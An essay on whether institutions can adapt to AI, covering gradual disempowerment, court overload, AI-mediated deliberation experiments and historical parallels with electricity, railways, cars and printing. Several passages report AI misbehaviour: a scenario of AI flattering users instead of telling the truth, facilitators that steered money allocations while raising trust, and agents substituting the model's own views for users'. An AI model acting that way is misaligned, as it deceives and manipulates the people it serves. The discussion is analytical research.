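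If AI leaves people poor, the political system could correct the economic one by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would solve an economic problem by giving the state economic leverage over its citizens. People who live on government payments no longer support the government through taxes, so they would depend on the state's goodwill when it has less reason to show any. Co-author David Duvenaud, in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, imagines citizens becoming full-time activists, because pressing the government for bigger payments would be their only way to get ahead.

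They give two further reasons for doubt. The links between systems carry bad influence as readily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. Similar incentives to replace people also act on firms, governments and culture at once, so there may be no healthy system left to correct the others. An effect that seems to reduce the original change could end up amplifying it.

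The tobacco example also supports the opposite conclusion, since governments did restrict smoking, though it took decades, and the habit lost much of its appeal. The example therefore doesn't show that correction fails when a powerful industry resists it. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that smokers and their families were still voters, workers and taxpayers throughout, but they then need the further claim that AI would take away the leverage that made correction possible.

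### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, made the best-known objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the story reduce to one of two familiar dangers. Either the AI is misaligned, meaning it does not pursue what people want, or a few people end up with most of the power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite AI being aligned is a tenth as likely as those catastrophes.

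His main argument is that even if wages vanish, people will still own the companies, land and computers, so the income from AI will go to human owners, who can have AI systems invest it for them. Those owners will also be the customers for what AI produces, including films and news, which should keep culture fairly friendly to humans. As for the state, he can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control. If their AI advisers were truthful, these leaders would hear about the danger in time, and there are few enough of them to make a deal.

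Kulveit answered that Davidson expects too much of formal power. Much of what the British state does is done in the King's name, though he has little say in it. The tax authority descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings, who, unlike today's King, could spend the money. Ownership is also fragile, because property has value only while a state enforces the owner's rights. Kulveit also expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an organisation rather than the people nominally in charge, who might end up approving whatever the organisation produced.

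Davidson asked why officials would not see their influence slipping and simply change the AI's goals. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud gives an example related to that of the King. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet a huge new source of wealth emerged that mostly passed them by. This example damages Davidson's case more than the King's does because, as another commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out, English kings did not lose power through quiet drift. Parliament's side beheaded one and drove out another.

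Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticizing. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies competing to please customers who preferred flattery to the truth. In this scenario, companies stop offering truthful AI on awkward subjects because it makes them look bad, and people adopt beliefs that excuse whatever keeps them competitive. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

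He may well be right that some people would stay in control, but he also agrees that states would lose their incentive to look after citizens whose labour had no value, and that power could pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials. Courts and legislatures that answered only to that group would have stopped protecting nearly everyone else. Whether the group stays in charge of its AI is vital for other reasons, but either way, most people would already have lost the means to make institutions respond to them.

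Davidson also replies that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. This is adaptation optimism again, with the same unstated premise that people will remain able to respond. But a slow loss of influence could reduce, year by year, the number of people in a position to act on what they learn.

### Overload from outside

*AI and Leviathan*, a 2023 series of essays by Samuel Hammond, makes an argument based on transaction costs. Hammond works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in Washington. Transaction costs are the costs of dealing with other people beyond the price of what is exchanged, including the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms, checking that the other side keeps to them and enforcing the agreement if it does not. Hammond's argument does not depend on governments being automated or paid work ending.

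When these costs fall, people can do things that institutions once had to do for them, or do much more of what institutions allow. Ride-hailing apps are a small-scale example. Once an app could match strangers, track the journey and collect ratings, passengers had less need for a city taxi commission to vouch for the driver. Companies such as Uber grew large while regulators were still deciding how to treat them.

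By reducing the money and effort needed to make legal claims, AI can also overwhelm public bodies with more matters, or more difficult ones, than they can deal with properly in the time available. Public bodies have often kept up because making a legal claim was hard work, though nobody designed it that way to limit their workload. A lawsuit took either a lawyer's fees or weeks of effort, as did a detailed objection to a proposed regulation. US agencies generally have to answer significant objections before they can finish a rule.

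AI removes much of the effort of filing a document, but not the official's work of responding to it. A litigant can produce a motion in minutes without understanding it, and the judge still has to read it, check it and give reasons for the ruling. Anyone with a phone can now add to this workload, but the capacity to handle it grows slowly because legislatures set budgets and procedures.

Hammond fears that the state could become too weak to keep order, leaving private companies to do its work for those who can pay, or that it could use the same cheap monitoring to watch and control everybody. He places free societies in a narrow corridor between these outcomes, an image he takes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. He compares AI with the printing press, which also upset the balance between rulers and ruled, and he wants governments to adopt AI quickly enough to keep pace.

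When AI-drafted filings overload the courts, appointing more judges could solve part of the problem. But overload also makes it harder for an institution to adapt when it uses up the time the institution needs to change. The people who would design a better procedure for AI-drafted filings are often busy reading them.

Institutions can also reduce the load without new technology by charging fees, limiting the length and number of filings, or barring a persistent offender, as the Florida appeal court did with a disbarred lawyer. Each of these measures restores some of the old barrier and shuts out some people with good claims. Hammond therefore makes a strong case that the load will rise but a weaker one that institutions could not ration it. Rationing would mostly hurt people who had only just gained a hearing.

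### Where the arguments conflict

A critic can't simply combine these arguments, because Hartzog and Silbey blame institutions for using AI, whereas Hammond thinks institutions will fail if they don't use it. Hammond would see Maritza Braswell, the Colorado judge who vets court documents with AI, as helping her court keep up with its workload, but Hartzog and Silbey would say the court is giving away its expertise.

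This conflict depends partly on the task. Software that checks whether a cited case exists saves time and takes little judgement away from anyone, while software that recommends a sentence for a defendant takes away a great deal. A court could partly satisfy both sides by accepting the citation checker and refusing the sentencing tool. Tasks between these two are harder to decide, such as summarising a long filing. A court under pressure would gladly hand over this dull work, but it is also how young clerks learn to spot bad arguments.

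*Gradual Disempowerment* conflicts with both Hartzog and Silbey's view and Hammond's. Hartzog and Silbey expect that institutions using AI will make bad decisions and lose public trust. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that might have less crime, less petty corruption and better services while its citizens lose their influence over it. They also list administrative efficiency among the pressures that push people out of government, so Hammond's remedy is part of what worries them.

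They and Hammond even disagree about who gains power, at least at first. Dela Torre, acting alone, made an insurer and a federal court deal with dozens of filings, which few people in her position could have done before. This gave her some power, though it was limited. She could force the court to read her arguments, but she could not make it accept them or change a law. A group that no longer has anything to withhold from a government may be in much the same position.

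The arguments also work on different timescales, so one problem could lead to another. Overload requires only that litigants use chatbots, which they already do. Decay from within requires institutions to hand over much of their work to AI, and the loss of dependence on people requires AI to replace most human labour. A court overloaded with filings may adopt AI in a hurry, let its clerks' skills lapse and later find that it needs fewer clerks. By then it might have no backlog, which would ease Hammond's concern, but Hartzog and Silbey would doubt that the court could still correct itself, and Kulveit and colleagues would question whether it still had a reason to listen to the people who appear before it.

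## The case that AI can help institutions adapt

AI lets a litigant draft a motion in minutes, and it can also help the people who have to deal with that motion. Those who take the third view agree with the critics that AI changes institutions, but they think AI can also make institutions better at adapting. An agency could use AI to search millions of records for signs of harm, help draft a rule, ask the public about the draft and check whether companies comply.

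Public consultation is one process that could be much better. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kidney transplants in the United States. In the early 2000s, people objected that the system for allocating kidneys might be unfair to older patients and neglect medical urgency. Many rounds of public consultation led to a new system that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups praised the new system, but the process took 20 years.

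### Staying in the narrow corridor

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider what very capable AI could do for governments and to them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people at every decision-making task. Hammond is the economist who warned that cheap legal claims could overwhelm public bodies, but in this paper he and his co-authors write more about what those bodies could gain.

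Its framework is the "narrow corridor" that Hammond used in *AI and Leviathan*. In this framework, a state too weak to keep order is an "absent Leviathan", and one too strong for its citizens to restrain is a "despotic Leviathan" (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state). The corridor between them is narrow because the state and its citizens both keep trying to gain power, and a new technology can suddenly favour one of them.

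AI could push a society into despotism by making surveillance cheap. Many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully. Human drivers often roll through a stop sign when the junction is empty, and police officers usually let it go. Tesla's self-driving software learned to do the same from human drivers, which led to a recall in 2022. The same strictness would be oppressive if cameras applied it to everyone. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit, because full enforcement of a badly written law makes its faults obvious and may prompt reform. This would help only if the people hurt by the law could still get it changed.

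A society could also leave the corridor on the other side if AI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than in government. People could use it to build financial structures too complex for officials to follow, or to create fake identities. Even if people used AI honestly, billions of agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any regulator could track.

The paper's best example of what governments could gain from AI is American tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service audits a high share of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and the burden falls heavily on Black single mothers. One reason is that their tax returns are simple enough for old, rule-based software to handle. Better AI could consider the context before starting an audit over a small discrepancy, and could also handle the complicated returns of the rich.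 This might correct a distortion that the older software helped create.

Bullock and colleagues propose hybrid institutions, in which AI does much of the work and people keep judgement and responsibility. To prepare a decision, one AI agent might review the licensing rules, another check case law and a third gather missing data. A human official would then approve or reject the recommendation. People would still carry out welfare assessments in person and handle delicate diplomacy. Bullock and colleagues also call for technology that protects privacy, better ways to explain what an AI system has done, and experiments that start locally.

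The official who approves the recommendations is the weak point in this design, because someone who approves hundreds a day may stop reading them. The proposal also doesn't resolve Hartzog and Silbey's worry about lost expertise. Bullock and colleagues expect that AGI would do most government tasks better and more cheaply than people. A government would then have to keep its human officials for accountability, even when they slowed it down.

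### Power spread out or concentrated

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, focus more on AI that governments and politicians already use, including tools that help write laws and help judges interpret legal language. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), they assume AI will change democracy and ask how people can use it to distribute power rather than concentrate it. They expect it to make civil servants more effective and government more responsive, but not to replace officials soon. The book's page on Schneier on Security describes a four-part programme: reform and regulate AI, resist harmful uses of it, use it responsibly in public services, and renovate democratic institutions.

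*How Artificial Intelligence Is Rewiring Democracy*, from Schneier on Security, describes a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, who promised in 2024 to let an AI system make all his decisions. He came fourth with 3 percent of the vote. This use of AI was unusually easy for voters to spot and reject because the candidate had announced it. They would have had less chance to object if a mayor had quietly started following a chatbot's advice after the election.

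Their other case is still mostly a proposal. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, imagine an AI system that tracks every issue on the ballot and votes on a citizen's behalf, based on that person's political preferences. Each person would have their own system, unlike in Cheyenne, where one would have decided for everybody. Such a proxy could detect a harmful clause in a bill its owner would never have read. They warn, however, that it could erode people's democratic instincts. A citizen who had stopped following politics would also find it hard to tell when the proxy misrepresented their views.

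### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment in this field kept people in charge of their own opinions and used AI as a mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system from Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question:

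1. Members of a small group, usually five people, each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picked the most promising ones.
4. The members ranked these statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
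5. The system used the criticisms to write new versions, and the members voted again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator. The mediator was a participant whom the researchers had trained and promised a bonus for each winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's version 56 percent of the time. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but the study found no difference in whether the two sets of statements included the minority's view.

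The procedure also left groups less divided. The gap between the shares of members for and against a proposal grew by about eight percentage points, but did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Opinions converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so private mediation may matter more than having a machine do it. The machine's clearest advantage is that it wrote a statement in seconds, while a person needed several minutes.

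The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population, who met for an hour a week over three weeks. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one heard no expert evidence. The machine could not check facts either, so it could help people agree on how to respond to a harm, but not find out whether the harm was real or what had caused it.

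Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, so a machine that searches for it may work against real deliberation. The objection matters for adaptation because a new technology may harm only a few people, and a statement that everyone can accept might leave out their concerns. The study offers some reassurance, because minorities made up 29 percent of divided groups on average, but their opinions had a weight of about 36 percent in the revised statements.

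Nobody yet knows how well the method works in large groups. A person could not combine a thousand opinions, and could not easily check a machine's attempt, which might include invented ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand people into a hundred "tables" of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. Participants could inspect the statement at every stage, which would make errors easier to find, but the idea still needs testing.

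### Later tests and a real consultation

Newer experiments have had more mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 879 participants in total, asking groups of three to divide money among charities after a five-minute online chat. Their answers determined how a real $7,200 was spent. An AI facilitator did not significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred having one, mainly because it seemed more inclusive, but they did not take part more equally.

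The facilitators also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions. This is a problem for a public body, because people are unlikely to look for bias in a process they trust. The main comparison used a small model and very short discussions, so a better system might be more helpful, but it might also be better at steering people.

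AI's effect on participation can depend on what the AI does. A 2025 test on the discussion platform adhocracy+ found that recommending comments to users increased participation without making them feel less in control, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026). But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, which found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was running it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An institution that used AI to run deliberations could therefore hear less from the people most worried about AI.

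The largest test outside the laboratory took place around Bowling Green, Kentucky. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, people in Warren County could post ideas about the next 25 years and vote on other people's. Nearly 8,000 took part, about a tenth of Bowling Green's population by PBS's count. They submitted 3,940 ideas and voted more than a million times, according to Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then used AI to group the ideas and measure how much agreement each attracted. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas* says this took minutes instead of days or weeks.

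Residents chose whether to take part, and they did not deliberate with one another as the British groups had. Still, Bowling Green is good evidence that AI can greatly reduce the work of reading what thousands of people have written, which was one of the things that kept consultations small.

### A representative for everyone

AI can save readers' time more easily than participants' time, because people still have to write opinions and consider other people's. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform meant to remove that limit by having AI agents deliberate for their users, much as Schneier and Sanders's proxy would. An agent interviews its user, remembers what it learns and joins debates on its own. It writes an opinion, ranks proposed statements and may write a statement itself. Users receive a weekly email about something their agent has done and can correct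 it.

By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents and had held 140 deliberations. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were noticeably more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic (similarity of 0.745 versus 0.649, where 1 is the maximum). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer user profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agents partly fill gaps in their knowledge of a user with the model's own views. A legislature that consulted a million such agents might mistake what are mostly the views of a few AI models for the views of a million people.

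Better technology might fix this, but Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) that even a perfectly loyal representative for every person would not be enough. Companies and states would have representatives too, he notes, and could spend far more on them. A large company can already hire better lawyers than most people can, but those lawyers are human, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit them. Someone with a cheap AI model would have less chance against a company running the best one. A company's agents could also share information and follow one strategy, while millions of personal agents with different goals would struggle to act together.

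How much this matters depends on what the representative is doing. In a negotiation or a lawsuit, a stronger opponent can cancel out whatever help a person gets. But someone claiming a benefit mostly has to show that they qualify, so a cheap assistant could be good enough. Kulveit thinks that representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. This risks circularity, because AI representatives were supposed to help keep the state responsive. A state that is still responsive could avoid the problem by establishing rights to good representation before citizens lose the power to demand them.

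### Who gets the tools first

Companies may get useful AI well before the agencies that oversee them. A firm can buy a tool as soon as it seems profitable, but an agency has to fit it to old computer systems, established procedures and the habits of its staff. Courts already have this problem, because litigants are adopting AI faster than they are. The US Food and Drug Administration's trouble with its AI system Elsa suggests that agencies can't solve the problem just by hurrying.

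The best reply is that a regulator doesn't need tools as good as a company's, because it has powers the company lacks. It can demand information in a form its own software can check, and withhold a licence until the company complies. Bullock and colleagues note that when people moved from cash to electronic payments, governments could see far more of the economy, which helped to suppress black markets in countries such as India. Cryptocurrencies then gave criminals new ways to launder money. The reply therefore applies better to banks and drug companies, which need the state's permission to operate, than to anonymous users or individual litigants.

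### Dependence on suppliers

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and another part of Google analysed the Bowling Green consultation using a Google model. A city that used these tools to ask its residents about a new Google data centre would almost certainly raise suspicion. An institution that relies on an AI company may also hesitate to regulate it. Bullock and colleagues warn that if many agencies used one model, it could make the same harmful decision in all of them, while each agency's overseers looked only at their own part.

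*Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed ten projects that OpenAI had funded to involve the public in decisions about AI. It found that the projects shared mostly unstated assumptions, and it encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

Governments can reduce this dependence. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, a French commission co-chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion recommended open-source models, shared public computing and stronger competition rules for AI. Polis, the voting platform in Bowling Green, is already open source. In the 2024 study of the Habermas Machine, its small, specially trained model did better than a larger and newer general one, so a public body may not always need the leading company's latest product. But most of these remedies need legislation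 or public money, and they will be harder to introduce once agencies can't function without their suppliers.

### Whether anyone acts

An institution may fail to act on a problem even after AI has identified it. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which an AI model picked out fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist, but the department responded slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

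MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) called government action the real test of the Bowling Green project. In April 2026, more than a year after voting closed, local planners were still matching residents' priorities to sections of the county's long-term plan. That pace is not unreasonable for a 25-year plan, but the minutes that AI saved are few compared with the time the planning has taken.

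California offers a more encouraging example. In July 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to become more efficient and to ask their workers for ideas. ACSS's *"Engaged California" Deliberative Democracy Survey Results* (2026) reports that more than 1,400 employees took part in the online consultation over ten weeks. They proposed 2,600 ideas, and the state is acting on some of them, according to QOSHE's *Good news* (2026). However, officials already had a reason to use the ideas because the governor had asked for them.

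Supporters of these tools can reply that politicians sometimes do nothing because they don't know what the public would accept, which they can learn from a good consultation. California has since asked residents about AI itself, and Engaged California's *What we heard* says that more than 2,700 took part. If their answers show broad support for a rule, legislators will find it harder to excuse inaction by saying that the public is divided.

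Officials could still ignore the answers to a consultation if they had nothing to fear from the people who gave them. In Bowling Green, officials could use AI to learn that residents were fed up with the traffic, but the residents had leverage because they could vote those officials out if nothing changed.

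## How electricity, cars and earlier technologies changed institutions

American voters in the 1920s had the same power over their officials as the residents of Bowling Green, but much of what they read about the electricity companies secretly came from those companies. Institutions responded to electricity and the car, as adaptation optimists point out, but both technologies also changed the press, the police and the courts. Printing, railways and the telegraph had also changed institutions earlier.

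### How electricity companies shaped the debate about themselves

By the early 1920s most Americans in cities had electricity at home, but they still disagreed about who should own the supply. Nobody wanted several companies running wires down the same street, so each town would have a monopoly. Supporters of public ownership expected a private monopoly to overcharge its customers and bribe aldermen, while their opponents expected a public one to lose money and hire politicians' friends. The historian David Nye writes in *Public Relations as Covert Political Communication* that either side could have been right in theory, so most debates relied on examples of towns where power cost more or less.

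The private companies therefore had a strong motive to control the examples. Their trade body, the National Electric Light Association (NELA), represented more than 500 large utilities with over 90 percent of US output, according to DeSmog's *How the Electric Utilities Industry Created One of the ‘Largest’ Propaganda Campaigns* (2023). Nye describes a NELA-supported news agency in the Northwest that sent articles to newspapers, which printed them free as news, often without knowing who was behind them. In New England in 1923, newspapers carried the equivalent of 156 pages of NELA's material. More than a tenth of it consisted of editorials and letters from prominent citizens, and NELA's publicity staff had written many of the letters for local people to sign.

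Some of the material was false. In 1926 every member of Congress received a University of Minnesota professor's pamphlet about Ontario, which had the largest public power project in North America. He concluded that farmers there paid about as much for electricity as American farmers did, when they actually paid about 40 percent as much. The pamphlet did not mention that NELA had sponsored the research and paid for the printing.

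RSA's *Out of business*, an extract from a book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes similar work at other universities. A professor in Colorado received $1,692.33, about a year's salary, for a survey that found fault with the state's municipal power plants. NELA also paid academics to rewrite textbooks and pressed publishers to change or withdraw books it disliked. One executive said colleges "can say things that we cannot say and be believed".

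The campaign worked mainly through information, though the companies' money also gave them leverage over editors, professors and publishers. Electricity itself did none of this, and any rich monopoly might have done the same, but legislatures have to deal with a technology and its owners together. Electricity had created an industry with much to lose from regulation and enough money to influence the people who would decide on it.

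### Exposure and reform

In 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. The commission sent its own accountants and engineers to examine the companies' records, and held public hearings at which the companies could cross-examine its witnesses. By September 1935 it had gathered about 48,000 pages of testimony and 6,400 exhibits (Federal Trade Commission, 1935), and had written a separate report on the industry's propaganda. Nye nevertheless found very little in that report about the part played by the chairman and the president of General Electric.

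The inquiry also explained how the industry had escaped regulation. A handful of holding companies, which owned shares in other companies, controlled most of the utilities. A state could regulate the local utility, but usually not the holding company that sold it management and other services. Profit on these services was sometimes 50 to over 300 percent of their cost. State regulators had authority over what the commission called a "hollow corporate shell". Constitutional doctrines of the time also limited what states could do, according to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a Securities and Exchange Commission staff report.

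In 1935 Congress took up a bill with a "death sentence" clause, which would let the SEC abolish holding companies that could not show they belonged to an integrated system. Beito (2018), in *New Deal Mass Surveillance*, reports that more than 800,000 letters and telegrams against the bill had reached Congress by the end of June. The House then rejected the clause. Two weeks later, the manager of a telegraph office in Warren, Pennsylvania, told senators that a utility's representative had written some of the telegrams, added 1,300 names from the city directory and paid to send them, according to *Bogus Telegrams*, a newspaper report from that July.

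It is still unclear how much of the protest was fake. The U.S. Senate's *Hugo Black Lobby Investigation* says that of some 15,000 telegrams, private citizens had paid for only three. Wendell Willkie, who ran a utility company, said the fakes were a tiny fraction of the protests. Both may have been right, since 15,000 telegrams were a small part of 800,000 messages.

Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act that August, with a softer version of the clause. The SEC then had to break up the holding companies, and had largely finished by 1952. By the early 1980s, the SEC thought the Act had achieved its purpose and asked Congress to repeal it. The repeal took effect in February 2006 (Melnyk and Lamb, 2006, *PUHCA's Gone*). Congress took seven years from the start of the inquiry to pass the law, and the SEC took another 17 to carry out most of it.

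This is a good precedent for optimists, because institutions exposed and restrained the utility companies even though the companies had influenced the press, the universities and Congress. But the Depression had made the industry an easier target by ruining many people who owned utility shares. The investigators also had excellent evidence, because federal rules required telegraph companies to keep copies of telegrams and someone had to pay for each one. A lobbyist with an AI model could send 1,300 differently worded emails for very little money, without dealing with a telegraph manager who might remember him.

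Senator Hugo Black's committee, which had uncovered the fake telegrams, also did harm. With help from the Federal Communications Commission, it went on to search about five million private telegrams for any sign of political activity. Its targets included journalists and other critics of the government. Courts corrected this mistake fairly quickly by limiting the committee's powers in 1936.

The campaign's lasting effect is harder to judge. NELA disbanded but re-formed as the Edison Electric Institute, which is still a powerful lobby, and private companies still supply most American electricity. In *How did Americans come to trust markets more than government?*, Oreskes and Conway (2023) describe the campaign as part of a longer business effort that turned Americans against government. They treat the change in opinion as proof that the propaganda worked, but the Vietnam War and the inflation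 of the 1970s also damaged trust in government. By their own account, business groups lost most of their fights against the public power schemes of the 1930s.

### Cars and the police

Widespread driving changed American policing. In *Policing the Open Road* (2019), the legal historian Sarah Seo argues that before cars, police dealt mostly with people on the margins of society, such as vagrants and drunks, while churches, clubs and other private associations kept most respectable citizens in order. Once those citizens began driving, nearly all of them broke speed limits or parking rules. Towns hired more police, and encounters with officers became an ordinary part of life.

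The courts had to decide when officers could search a car without a warrant. In December 1921, federal agents enforcing Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, stopped George Carroll and John Kiro on the road from Detroit to Grand Rapids. They searched the car without a warrant and found 68 bottles of whisky and gin behind the upholstery. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld the search. It ruled that officers with probable cause to think a car held contraband could search it at once, because the driver could leave before they got a warrant.

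This was a sensible answer to a problem that had not arisen with houses, and it came only 17 years after Ford launched the Model T. But it also meant that the officer on the road, rather than a judge issuing a warrant, decided beforehand whether a search was justified. A judge reviewed that decision later if somebody brought the case to court.

The new rule gave police leverage over drivers and also limited what courts could learn about the road searches they now supervised. A driver whose car contained nothing illegal had little reason to hire a lawyer, so judges mainly saw searches that had found something. Justice Robert Jackson made this point in a 1949 dissent about another car search, saying he was convinced that there were many unlawful searches of innocent people "about which we never hear".

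Some of these problems have lasted a century. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed officers to stop a driver for a minor traffic offence even if they really wanted to look for something else, a practice that critics say falls most heavily on Black drivers. By contrast, deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than 90% since the 1920s, and in 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. Institutions adapted much better to the car's physical dangers than to the power it gave the police, even though legislatures and courts could still act on both.

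### Railways and the state legislatures

Railways influenced institutions mainly through leverage. A farmer with only one line nearby had to pay what it charged, and a town that the tracks bypassed could decline. The companies also gave free travel passes to legislators, judges and newspaper editors, and hired many of the best lawyers. In the early 1870s, angry farmers and merchants in the Midwest persuaded several states to regulate rates anyway. Wisconsin passed one of the strictest laws in 1874, but the railways fought back, and the legislature repealed most of it within two years.

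California is the clearest case of an industry capturing its regulator. In 1879 voters adopted a new constitution with an elected commission to regulate the railways, but the Southern Pacific soon dominated the commission. The company remained the most powerful force in the state's politics until 1910, when Hiram Johnson won the governorship by promising to force it out. The next year Californians strengthened the commission and gained the power to propose and pass laws by popular vote, partly to bypass the legislature.

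The Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that states could not regulate railway rates for journeys that crossed state lines. Congress responded within months with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required "reasonable and just" rates, banned secret discounts and created the first major federal regulatory agency. The agency was weak at first. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek its abolition, arguing that it satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising very little. By 1897 court rulings had stripped the agency of much of the power it claimed. Congress gave it the power to set maximum rates in 1906, about 35 years after the first Midwestern laws.

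For decades the railways had shaped the institutions that regulated them, but never completely. Farmers had votes, and merchants and manufacturers who hated high rates had money and newspapers of their own. The railways also depended on all of them for freight. If these opponents lost in one legislature, or a new agency failed, they were still strong enough to try again. Under the conditions that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people whom AI had made economically unnecessary could not count on a second attempt.

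### The telegraph and the printing press

The telegraph changed both the news available to newspapers and who supplied it. In 1846 several New York papers began to share the cost of gathering news by fast messenger and wire, an arrangement that became the Associated Press. After 1866 Western Union carried most American telegrams and gave the Associated Press favourable terms. Member papers could keep local rivals out of the service. A small-town editor could print yesterday's news from Washington, but had little choice about where to get it. Nye thinks wire services and news bureaus later made it easier for organisations such as NELA to slip their own material into public debate.

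Institutions were slow to respond to the telegraph. Reformers asked Congress for decades to create a public telegraph service, but it never did. In 1910 Congress put telegraph companies under the agency that regulated railways. The Associated Press was almost a century old when the Supreme Court struck down its rules letting members shut out competitors, in 1945.

The telegraph also improved markets, because traders in one city could learn the price of wheat in another within minutes, but it created a new kind of fraud. "Bucket shops" let customers bet on prices as they came over the wire, without buying any wheat or shares, and some of the shops cheated. The Chicago Board of Trade, a commodity exchange, spent years trying to stop the shops from getting its prices, and in 1905 the Supreme Court confirmed its right to withhold them. The exchange could cut the shops off because it still controlled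 the information the fraud depended on.

Hammond is most worried by the precedent of printing, which he links in *AI and Leviathan* to the English Civil War of the 1640s. More books and pamphlets helped religious dissenters find one another and made people more aware of neighbours who disagreed with them. Controls on the press then collapsed while Parliament was challenging the King, and the conflict ended in mass violence and the King's execution. Some clergy had seen the danger a century earlier. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* quotes a vicar who told his congregation that "we must root out printing or printing will root us out".

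Hammond dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but it came in 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court that had enforced them. In 1643 Parliament tried to bring licensing back. His wider argument is also uncertain, as he partly concedes when he calls the causes of the war complex. The King's finances and his quarrel with Scotland mattered too, and the Dutch had very busy presses in those years without a civil war.

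Even so, printing is the best example here of a technology that weakened the institutions trying to control it. The Crown and the Church had licensed books to suppress dissent, and books helped the dissenters overthrow both. England eventually adapted. Licensing lapsed for good in 1695, more than two centuries after William Caxton set up the country's first press, and a freer press helped keep governments in check. But the adaptation came after a civil war and 11 years without a king, and many people who lived through it would not have called it a success.

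### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi point out that scholars who ask whether AI resembles steam power or electricity have paid less attention to how institutions changed during the Industrial Revolution. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Social Technology* (2026), groups AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as "social technologies". These reorganise the relationships between people, and one of their main functions is to process information.

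The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who worked on both AI and public administration. He held that people can take in only a small part of a complicated world, so they build institutions that simplify it. Farrell and Shalizi call the results "coarse-grainings", summaries that keep a few features and discard the rest. A buyer can see the price of wheat without knowing about the harvest, and an official can use census categories to count people without meeting them. A language model is another coarse-graining, one that summarizes an enormous body of text.

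In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders began to sort grain into grades, so buyers no longer had to inspect each load. This made a national market possible. But a grade summarized the grain's quality and left out differences within the grade, so the owners of grain elevators, where farmers sold their crops, could mix good grain with bad until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain why, because the system looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble explaining what AI is doing to them.

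Illinois eventually responded to the farmers' complaints. In 1871 it put grain inspection under state control, and in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld its power to regulate what elevators charged. Farrell and Shalizi give Maoist China as an example of the harm false summaries can do. Provincial officials there exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain on the basis of those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The government had no reliable way to discover its mistake because it depended on the same false reports for information about the harvest.

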